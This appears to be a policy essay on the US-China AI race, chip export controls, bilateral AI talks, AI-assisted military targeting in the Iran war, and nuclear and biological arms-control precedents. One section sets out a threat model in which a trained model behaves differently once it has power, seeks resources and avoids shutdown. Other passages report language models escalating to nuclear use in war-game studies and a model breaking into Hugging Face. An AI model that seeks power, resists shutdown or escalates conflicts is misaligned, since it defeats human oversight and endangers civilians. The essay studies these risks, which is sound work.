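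How far rivalry between states weakens the case for regulating AI depends on where the harm comes from. A law that makes laboratories screen orders for synthetic DNA protects Americans whatever China does, and it hardly slows AI developers. A rule for American models gives much less protection against a foreign model that anyone can download. To deal with that model, a government needs defences at home or an agreement with the country where the developer works.

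Abiri's three premises also describe a government that wants to win, but a government may loosen its rules merely to avoid losing, even if it does not expect a lasting lead of its own. If leads are brief, however, falling behind is also temporary, so an official who accepts Abiri's evidence on catching up has less reason to seek a lead or to fear a rival's.

### Three dangers of a race

Rendall and colleagues argue that the United States should avoid provoking a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The most obvious danger is that the United States could lose, since at most one country can win. It would then have escalated a contest that benefited its rival.

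Rivalry between states could also lead to war. Military AI leaves commanders less time to decide in a crisis, and a weaker state that fears a sudden attack might let machines decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating such decisions, though several nuclear powers have recently pledged to keep humans in control. A state might also attack a rival to stop it from completing a superintelligent system, as states have sometimes fought preventive wars against rising powers.

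Rendall and colleagues are unsure about preventive war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing the data centres of a nuclear power would be extremely dangerous. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and clear signs of an intelligence explosion could make leaders as willing to take that risk. Taiwan, which China claims, makes many of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race could also help turn a crisis there into a war.

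The winner of an AI arms race could lose control of its own AI, a danger with no precedent in earlier arms races. Developers reward a model for its behavior, often without knowing the reasons behind it. A model may behave well in training for reasons that lead it to act very differently once it has real power. It would also have a reason to seek resources and avoid being switched off, because both help it achieve almost any goal. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

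A race between states leaves less time for safety research and encourages secrecy, so fewer outsiders can examine the risks. It also gives the least cautious competitor the most influence. If five governments each judge honestly whether a system is safe, the one that most underestimates the danger will launch it first, and the caution of the other four may make no difference.

If superintelligence is likely to escape control, neither side gains from building it first, unlike in a missile race, where the winner can control its missiles. A government that understands this has a selfish reason to stop. However, Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind. In Armstrong's model, this corresponds to enmity so high that a rival's victory seems almost as bad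 as a catastrophe.

Officials who think superintelligence is science fiction are unlikely to start a war over it, but they are also unlikely to insist on precautions against losing control of it. Convincing them that it is a real possibility could lead to more safety research or to a more desperate race, depending partly on whether they think it can be controlled.

### The case for racing

Supporters of racing can accept all of these dangers and argue that somebody will build very powerful AI anyway and that it matters who does.

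The political scientist A. F. K. Organski argued that peace is more likely when one side is much stronger, because the stronger side does not need to fight and the weaker side would be foolish to. A 2018 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that an early leader in AI would gain advantages that build on one another. Better AI might improve intelligence gathering, cyber operations and military planning at the same time.

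Some American politicians and AI executives distrust China's government. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that authoritarian regimes had used AI to strengthen their armed forces, spy on people and spread propaganda abroad. In 2023 Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has since called for slower frontier development, told Congress that a pause would only "hand over its power" to adversaries with different values. If American companies stop and Chinese ones do not, a state with extensive censorship and surveillance gains. Critics of racing need an answer to this even if they are right that a race is dangerous.

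The most developed argument that a national lead in AI helps safety comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in June 2024 that a "healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He argued that the United States could use part of its lead for safety work at the critical moment, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Later that year the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most mental work.

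Armstrong's model gives some support to Aschenbrenner's argument, because the leader in the model takes more precautions when its lead is bigger. But the model takes the lead as given. In reality, a country that speeds up to widen its lead may make its rival speed up too, leaving both with less time for safety.

Rendall and colleagues object that the plan also requires China not to attack while the United States develops superintelligence, and then either to accept American terms or to lose a confrontation with bearable damage. They add that a monopoly on superintelligence could help a would-be dictator inside the United States as well as one abroad.

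Aschenbrenner also assumed that the leading country would choose to give up some of its lead for safety, but a country that wants to protect its lead will find this hard. According to the news report *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump expressed doubts about further safeguards in September 2026, when American companies were ahead, because he wanted the United States to keep its lead. He did sign the voluntary White House accord that month.

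### Whether there is a race

The United States talks and legislates as if it were in a race. The White House called its 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*, and Trump has written that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But Rendall and colleagues point out that the administration has repeatedly loosened chip controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chip to China under certain conditions. A government determined to reach superintelligence first would probably not let its rival buy the means to do the same. Rendall and colleagues also see much less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race.

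China's leaders use competitive language too. Abiri quotes President Xi Jinping, who in 2018 told officials to take "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies" and in April 2025 urged them to master high-end chips. But the official account of the 2025 meeting emphasised practical applications and self-reliance, and Xi warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". A country can want its own chips and better factories and weapons without trying to build superintelligence first.

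Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose work Rendall and colleagues cite, concludes that the story that China is racing to superintelligence came almost entirely from American sources, many of them in the technology industry, which has an interest in telling it. This is good evidence about where the story came from, but Beijing could have ambitions it does not announce. Rendall and colleagues also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

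Differences in computing power suggest that China would struggle to win an AI arms race soon. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), by Epoch AI, estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient. The estimate compares two sites, not the two countries' total computing power. It also doesn't show what China intends to do, since a country that is far behind may give up or try harder.

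In *The Great AI Game: The Race That Isn't One*, Johannes Späth (2026) of the Austrian Institute for International Affairs accepts that the United States and China are racing. Späth calls their contest "genuinely first-past-the-post", because the best models, the most computing power and the most talented people could determine which of them dominates the world. But Späth thinks it is a mistake to see every other country as part of the same race.

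Almost no other country can control every stage of AI production, from chips to finished models, however much it spends. Späth advises such countries to choose carefully whom they depend on and to use models that others have built. They can use others' models because openly available ones tend to match the performance of the leading models within months.

If a middle-sized country can get nearly the same AI a few months later, so can the loser of the race. Finishing first then brings only a few months' lead, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a winner-takes-all contest. Späth says the pattern holds only "for now" and may end if leading companies learn to stop others from copying their models. The value of winning therefore depends on how well companies protect their work, so the governments that are supposed to be racing cannot be sure how much they would gain by winning.

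On this evidence, the United States and China are in an AI race in the ordinary sense, since they compete hard and each believes it gains from being ahead. The evidence that both are racing to superintelligence is much weaker, and most of it comes from one side. But if American officials act as if both are, China may feel compelled to join in, which would create that race.

### Chip export controls

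The United States can lengthen its lead in AI by slowing China down, without making its own companies work faster. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, and American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best ones. Export controls require a seller to get a government licence before shipping such chips to certain countries.

Chinese companies got around the controls by renting computing power abroad. A developer in Beijing could train a model on Nvidia chips in another country without importing any. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule against this. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to keep companies from using data centres in third countries to circumvent existing restrictions.

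The US interim final rule on remote access to GPUs took effect on 19 November. According to a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Because buyers might divert chips to China, it also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies in those countries.

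Controls of this kind could make a race safer by giving the leader more room for precautions without requiring anyone to weaken a safety rule. The Business Times, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026), quoted unnamed sources saying that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost remote access entirely. If that is right, computing power matters more to the length of a lead than Abiri's figures from 2024 and 2025 suggest.

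Abiri doubts that controls produce a lasting advantage. Chinese companies responded to earlier controls by stockpiling chips, renting computing power abroad and speeding up their own chip development. DeepSeek trained its low-cost model on the H800, a chip also subject to US restrictions, and learned to get more out of limited hardware. Abiri also cites a study of thirty chip companies, which found that those affected by the controls spent more on research and produced more patents. But the Horinger estimate suggests that, despite this research, China had not replaced the lost chips by late 2026. The new rule also closes one of the workarounds that made the earlier controls look weak.

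The political harm is harder to measure. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations accused "a certain developed country" of seeking "technological hegemony" and "maliciously" obstructing other countries' development. Beijing would probably say this in any case, but it can cite the export controls as evidence. The controls also give Chinese leaders a strong reason to build a chip industry that the United States cannot cut off. If they succeed, Washington will have less influence over Chinese AI than it has now. If controls increase enmity as much as they increase the lead, Armstrong's formula predicts no gain in safety.

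American companies are divided. The AI Now Institute notes that talk of an arms race brings AI developers subsidies and protection from regulation, but deprives Nvidia and other suppliers of a huge market. Nvidia expected one set of export restrictions in 2025 to reduce its sales by $8 billion in one quarter. The government's changes of policy on chips may therefore result as much from lobbying as from any strategy towards China.

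### Talks between the United States and China

Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits, with the next due by the end of November, and to set up a channel through which each government can tell the other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical. Beijing calls the talks the AI Dialogue, while the White House calls them the Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

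According to China's account of Xi's meeting with Trump, Xi said China and the United States could work together to prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). But neither leader agreed to slow AI development. *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) notes that both had rebuffed recent calls from the American technology industry to do so.

An incident channel could help with one part of the security dilemma. If an American company's model broke into a Chinese hospital network, much as an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack and retaliate unless it received an explanation. A prompt warning could prevent that. However, the warning would also reveal to China that an American company had a model capable of the break-in, and Ding's work on safety warnings suggests that a rival may respond to such news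 by working faster. Governments may therefore hesitate to use the channel for the most serious incidents.

Two months later, on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue when they met in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Rivals have shared safety technology before. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because neither side wanted the other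 to have an accident.

Bessent also said that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences. The new chip rule, which BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote, took effect on the second day of the summit. The Treasury was therefore preparing to discuss safety with China while restricting China's access to computing power. The two policies are compatible, since the United States and the Soviet Union also negotiated while they competed. But the talks announced so far cover only information and testing, not limits on what either country may build or how fast.

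## Failures when armed forces adopt AI quickly

Washington and Beijing are preparing for possible AI accidents, but the United States has already used AI in a major war. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the US military used AI to help select targets on a large scale for the first time. The public record of what went wrong is incomplete because the Pentagon has not released its main investigation.

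### Software that advises and weapons that attack

Most military AI in use today is for decision support. These systems propose targets or courses of action to a person, who formally decides. Autonomous weapon systems can carry out attacks themselves, such as the guns some warships have long had that can fire at incoming missiles automatically.

Advisory software is easier to adopt because it works with weapons that an armed force already owns. A cruise missile needs only coordinates, whatever software proposed them. Advisory software also faces fewer rules. Rosen notes that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires rigorous testing before deployment but does not cover systems that generate targets for human approval. Armed forces have used such systems in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran.

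In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that language models were a long way from being able to make targeting decisions. It also reported that neither the US military nor its main software supplier, Palantir, had shown any wish to remove people from the process.

Leaving the decision to a person does not guarantee that the person considers it carefully. A decision-support system differs little from an autonomous weapon if the officer using it has a minute to approve each proposal and almost never rejects one.

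### The Maven system

Palantir's Maven Smart System is the Pentagon's main targeting software. It comes from Project Maven, which Google's staff protested against in 2018. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how it works, citing the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley. Maven collects radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data, and combines them into one picture of the battlefield. It then identifies the unit best placed to strike each target and suggests a plan of attack, including which munitions to use.

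Albergotti adds that Maven can suggest targets and help staff rank them, and that language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for it. Planning that once took hours or days now takes minutes. Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk’s Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes* reports that, according to a US government court brief, the Pentagon also uses xAI's Grok in Project Maven for operations against Iran.

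*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that, with Maven's help, American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and 13,000 in the first month. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said AI had allowed US forces to carry out more than twice as many strikes a day with far fewer analysts (*Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War*, International Business Times Australia). Sankar has a commercial interest in this claim, but the Pentagon was evidently satisfied too. In March, weeks into the war, it decided to make Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure its long-term funding.

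### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), an organisation that records civilian deaths in war, identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. A local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils.

The school was once part of the Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval base next to it. The New York Times (2026) found that a fence was built to separate the two between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images also showed three public entrances, a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. The evidence that an American missile hit the school is strong. The United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawk missiles, and a verified video shows one hitting the base that day.

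The Pentagon has published almost nothing about the strike. By June, according to Airwars, the US government had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base. In July, Cohen reported in CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that an independent officer had submitted findings in April to Central Command, which runs the war. About two dozen Democratic senators demanded to see them. When Fox News asked President Trump whether he would release the investigation, he answered, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report". The findings were still secret on 26 November.

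Most of what the public knows about the cause therefore comes from anonymous officials, who say the failure began long before the war. In March they told the New York Times that Central Command had set the coordinates using outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labelled the school a military target.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, explains why the label was not corrected. An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in an intelligence tool, but nobody had linked that tool to the official target database. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry.

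Cohen's sources say that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that the intelligence on some Iranian targets was severely out of date. They say the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings were built into the platform staff use to develop targets. If these sources are right, this is the clearest known link between haste and the children's deaths, because commanders knew that the data needed checking and went ahead anyway.

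In this account, the war itself caused the hurry. Hegseth had already told the Pentagon, in a January memorandum written partly to outpace China, to worry more about moving slowly than about flawed AI, but no public evidence connects the memorandum to the decision to bypass the warnings. The strike therefore shows the harm that haste can do, but it is weaker evidence about the effects of rivalry with China.

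### How much AI contributed

Accounts of AI's role changed over the year. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and that Claude identified points of interest for intelligence officers but did not directly create targets. Albergotti's sources also blamed people, particularly analysts who had missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database.

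In September, Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon's unreleased review of the strike. Investigators found that reliance on AI-assisted targeting contributed to it, along with old intelligence and old satellite images, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) lists cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm as another factor. Its headline overstates AI's role, since AI was one cause among several and the Pentagon has not publicly blamed it. Bloomberg also reported that Maven recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

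Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. In June, The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that month that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. It is plausible that he did not know, because Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks its models.

The March and September accounts can both be true. The original error was in the data, and software that turns data into proposed targets will reproduce such an error unless something in the process catches it. People can make the same mistake without AI. In 1999, the CIA used outdated maps to pick a target in Belgrade and mistook the Chinese embassy for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The military assumed the CIA had verified the site and bombed it, killing three people.

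AI can make such an assumption more tempting. People often accept a machine's advice even when they have reason to doubt it, a tendency called automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People who knew a little about AI were more prone to automation bias than those who knew nothing or a great deal. Trained targeting staff may behave differently from these members of the public, but an armed force that introduces AI quickly will have many users who know only a little about it.

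Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of Project Maven, sees a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review". However, trusting software too much cannot fully explain Minab if commanders also dismissed automatic warnings. They may have found it easier to accept output that sped up their work than output that slowed it down.

### Minutes per target

The Pentagon has not said how many people checked the first day's targets. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 reviewers each work 12 hours and divide 1,000 targets among them. They would have about 14 minutes per target, or about 7 minutes if two people had to check each one independently. With one person checking each target, 100 reviewers would have 72 minutes per target, and spending four hours on each would take about 333 reviewers.

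In fourteen minutes, operators may be able to compare a new satellite image with an old one if both are at hand, but they probably cannot query the agency that supplied the data and get a reply. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators have for such reviews is "exceedingly small" and that "mistakes will be made".

But staff did not have to do all the work on the first day. Albergotti reports that the Minab base was probably on a list that the United States had compiled over decades, subject to scrutiny by military lawyers, and that people would also have reviewed it 24 to 48 hours before the strike. With two days to prepare, the 20 reviewers in the example would have 29 minutes per target. The military also had years to notice the painted walls and the sports field. The rush at the start of the war removed a last chance to catch the error,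 but a slower war could have started with the same bad database entry.

The need for speed depends on the target, since a missile launcher on a truck may drive away within minutes but a building will still be there the next day. Checking buildings more carefully is a military disadvantage if it delays a surprise attack, but commanders could also leave doubtful ones for later. Axios reported that by July Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, was saying his forces had mostly exhausted the list of targets in Iran. The war continued, so waiting a few more days to strike doubtful buildings would probably not have hurt the United States much.

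The Decoder describes target vetting, an optional procedure for checking the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip this procedure on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used target vetting.

### US rules on testing and judgement

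Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, sets stricter requirements than any that apply to advisory software. Senior officials must approve most weapons that can select and attack targets on their own, once before development starts and again before forces use them. Developers must test the weapons in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need, which is also when people are most tempted to cut tests short.

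However, the Pentagon has cut the staff who check such tests. In May 2025, Hegseth reduced the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently oversees the testing of major weapons, from 94 people to about 45 (MIT Technology Review, 2025, *The Pentagon is gutting the team that tests AI and weapons systems*). He said the cuts would remove duplicated work and save about $300 million a year. The armed services still test their own weapons, but they have less incentive to report bad results because they want those weapons in service.

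Thorough testing matters because AI can fail when conditions differ from those in its training data. According to Pentagon figures published in 2024 and quoted by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. The system has had two years to improve since then, so these figures are weak evidence of how it performed in Iran. An enemy can also change the conditions on purpose. A Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets "because they are all still camouflaged".

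Better object recognition might not have saved the school, because a program can correctly recognise a building without knowing that children study there. The mistake at Minab involved an old database, the software that used it and the people who approved the result, so a test would have to cover all three. For instance, examiners could add outdated records to a target list during an exercise and count how many the staff caught while working at wartime speed. Directive 3000.09 does not require such tests for decision-support systems.

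### Language models in simulated crises

Armed forces could also ask AI for advice on whether to escalate a conflict. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that leaders may rely too heavily on this advice in a crisis, even though AI might miss things that people grasp intuitively, and an enemy could manipulate the AI. The paper also acknowledges that AI could make crises safer, since it may be less prone to the emotions and misjudgements that lead people into war.

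*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), an early study by Rivera and colleagues, tested how language models behave in simulated crises. In each simulation, eight copies of the same model each ran a fictional country for 14 turns. The study tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in scenarios that began neutrally, with an invasion or with a cyberattack. All five models escalated at least some of the time, often in ways that were hard to predict. The simulated countries tended to build up arms against one another, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

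In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared how language models and 214 national security experts responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled those of the experts, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices changed considerably with the details of the scenario.

In newer experiments for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the 21 games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none gave in or withdrew. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when the game had a deadline.

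The 95% figure comes from games that Payne designed around nuclear crises, where escalation is always an option, so it does not estimate how often AI advice would lead to nuclear war. Payne also did not have people play the games for comparison. Models may act differently in a game than in a real crisis, and newer models may behave differently from those tested. The effect of the deadline is more informative because it comes from comparing the same model with and without time pressure. It suggests that a model that seems cautious in an unhurried test may give more dangerous advice in a real crisis.

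### Whether armed forces will insist on reliable AI

Armed forces have strong reasons to want AI that works. A weapon that misses wastes money and may leave an enemy free to fire back, and one that mistakes friend for foe kills the user's own soldiers. More accurate targeting could also spare civilians. At Minab, software might have detected the school that people overlooked. Albergotti points out that an internet search would have revealed it, and The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want automatic checks against services such as Google Maps. Such checks take seconds, so they could make targeting safer without slowing it down.

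This incentive is strongest when a failure is obvious and hurts the armed force itself. A commander whose drones keep crashing will complain to the supplier or buy different ones. At Minab, by contrast, the missiles appear to have worked as intended and hit the place Central Command had chosen. The mistake harmed Iranian civilians, who have no say in what the Pentagon buys. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for AI tools designed to protect civilians, and therefore do not get them.

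Civilian deaths can also hurt the country that causes them. According to EconoTimes, a UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and at the Security Council, Iran's ambassador has cited the American use of AI. But this harm comes later, and it falls more on the country as a whole than on the officer who has to produce a target list quickly.

AI can make targeting more accurate without reducing the number of mistakes, because it can also increase the number of strikes. If an armed force hits the wrong target in 2% of 500 strikes, it makes 10 mistakes. If AI halves the error rate to 1% but lets the force carry out 1,000 strikes in the same time, it still makes 10. Sankar claims that AI more than doubled the daily number of strikes. If so, the error rate would have to fall by more than half for the daily number of mistakes to fall. AI would compare better if the extra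 strikes ended a war sooner, but that has not happened in Iran. Feldstein thinks that leaders there "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

The Pentagon also weakened the office that might have pressed for more checks. Congress created the office to prevent the accidental targeting of civilians, but Hegseth drastically reduced it soon after he became defense secretary in 2025, according to NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*. Shortly after the war began, he complained about "stupid rules of engagement" that interfere with winning. A larger office might not have stopped the strike, but the cuts left fewer people whose job was to check whether a target might be civilian.

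An armed force can learn from a mistake if it investigates quickly and shares its findings with the people who choose the next targets. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) criticises the Pentagon for having no rule that requires a pause and an independent audit after grave civilian harm. Cohen's sources say that, as of early July, leaders had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that would almost always follow such a strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review, and that it took time because the failures went back years. Meanwhile, the sources say, Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the people involved in the strike had told investigators, although commanders still bombing Iran could have used those accounts to avoid another strike like the one in Minab.

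## What existing weapons treaties control and where AI falls outside them

The Pentagon writes its own rules for testing AI and decides what to publish when a strike goes wrong. Most states have accepted outside limits on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and in some cases foreign inspectors. Whether similar limits could restrain an AI race depends on how the older ones work in practice, including how governments have cheated on them.

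### Nuclear weapons

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968 treats its parties unequally. The five states that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) must not help anyone else get the bomb, but the treaty sets no date for giving up their own. All other parties promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons. The United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026) counts 191 parties. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first nuclear test.

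A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to make. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) therefore keep accounts of the material. If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg, it should hold 110 kg. If inspectors measure only 101 kg, 9 kg are missing. The IAEA judges such gaps against a "significant quantity", the approximate amount that might be enough to make a bomb. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* gives it as 8 kg for plutonium, so this gap would be alarming. For highly enriched uranium, the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, lists 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235.

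Inspections, which the treaty calls safeguards, apply to private companies because they cover all peaceful nuclear activity on a non-nuclear state's territory, whoever runs it. Madden, in *IAEA's non-proliferation safeguards and industry's role*, describes how companies can design their plants to make inspections easier. Article III, as reproduced in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, also bars parties from supplying nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear state unless safeguards cover the material.

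In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states and made more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites, but it could vouch for all nuclear material in only 75 states. In most of the others it could vouch only for the material the government had declared, which does little to rule out a secret programme. Iraq ran one in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites. States responded with an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places, but each state chooses whether to accept it.

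International accounting for nuclear material can break down quickly, as it has in Iran. The United States and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and inspectors have not returned to those sites since. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that a stock of uranium close to weapons grade, which the IAEA had previously verified, remains unaccounted for. The agency is also "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran has declared but not opened to inspectors (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Iran blames "acts of aggression" for its failure to apply safeguards normally (IAEA, 2026). It has other reasons to keep inspectors out, but any government asked to open its data centres would think of the same objection, that inspection reports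 can show an enemy what to target.

The IAEA's board can report a violation to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The five nuclear-weapon states are the Council's five permanent members, so each can veto action against itself or an ally. A state can also leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

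The same five states accept inspections voluntarily and only at selected facilities, from which they can withdraw material. Each can veto any amendment to the treaty. Article VI requires all parties to pursue negotiations "in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but it sets no deadline. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five worked together at the conference to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. This was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed text. It failed mainly because the United States and Iran could not agree on wording about Iran.

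### The end of New START

Separate treaties between Washington and Moscow capped the arsenals that the NPT did not limit. The last of these, New START, allowed each side to deploy at most 1,550 long-range nuclear warheads. Both exchanged data on their forces, and before the pandemic they made 18 inspections a year, according to CFR's *Nukes Without Limits*. They also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and other means of monitoring.

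President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023, which ended the inspections and the data exchange. Nearly three years later, Chatham House's *The US and Russia's nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026) still found no evidence of large-scale breaches. A limit can evidently hold for a while without inspectors if each side can watch the other from space and expects a response to cheating. Governments could not monitor each other's AI models from space.

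New START expired on 5 February 2026, and for the first time since 1972 no treaty caps long-range nuclear weapons (FAS, *The Aftermath*). The United States had not replied to a Russian offer to keep to the limits informally for a year (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). President Trump wanted a new treaty, and American officials complained that the old one ignored Russia's shorter-range weapons and China's growing arsenal. In November, Trump, Xi and Putin declared in Shenzhen that nuclear war "must never be fought", but they announced no arms control talks, and Reuters described the declaration as symbolic (*Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

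China refuses to negotiate reductions in nuclear weapons while the United States and Russia have far more warheads. A similar problem would arise in talks on AI. China has less computing power than the United States, so it would have little reason to accept a limit that kept it behind. The United States would be just as reluctant to accept a limit that let China catch up.

### Biological weapons

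The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but provides no routine way to check compliance. It prohibits germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, so a vaccine laboratory may legally hold anthrax. This definition is sensible because the same strains, fermenters and staff can serve medicine or war, but it means that whether someone has violated the treaty depends largely on what they intend to do.

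The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and was one of its three depositaries, then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine developer and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments suspected the truth but could not prove it, and Russia acknowledged the programme only in 1992, after a senior scientist defected.

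States spent much of the 1990s negotiating a protocol to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss states determined to cheat while exposing the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. People raise similar objections to inspecting AI companies.

A working group has been trying since 2022 to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, and any government can block its report. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that at a meeting in August, delegates refused in formal session to confirm wording they had accepted informally. The group's chair told them that AI had recently helped to design viruses not previously seen in nature and that governance was falling behind. Delegates had agreed on about 90% of the draft text by the second day, but verification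 was among the points still in dispute. The group's last session begins on 7 December.

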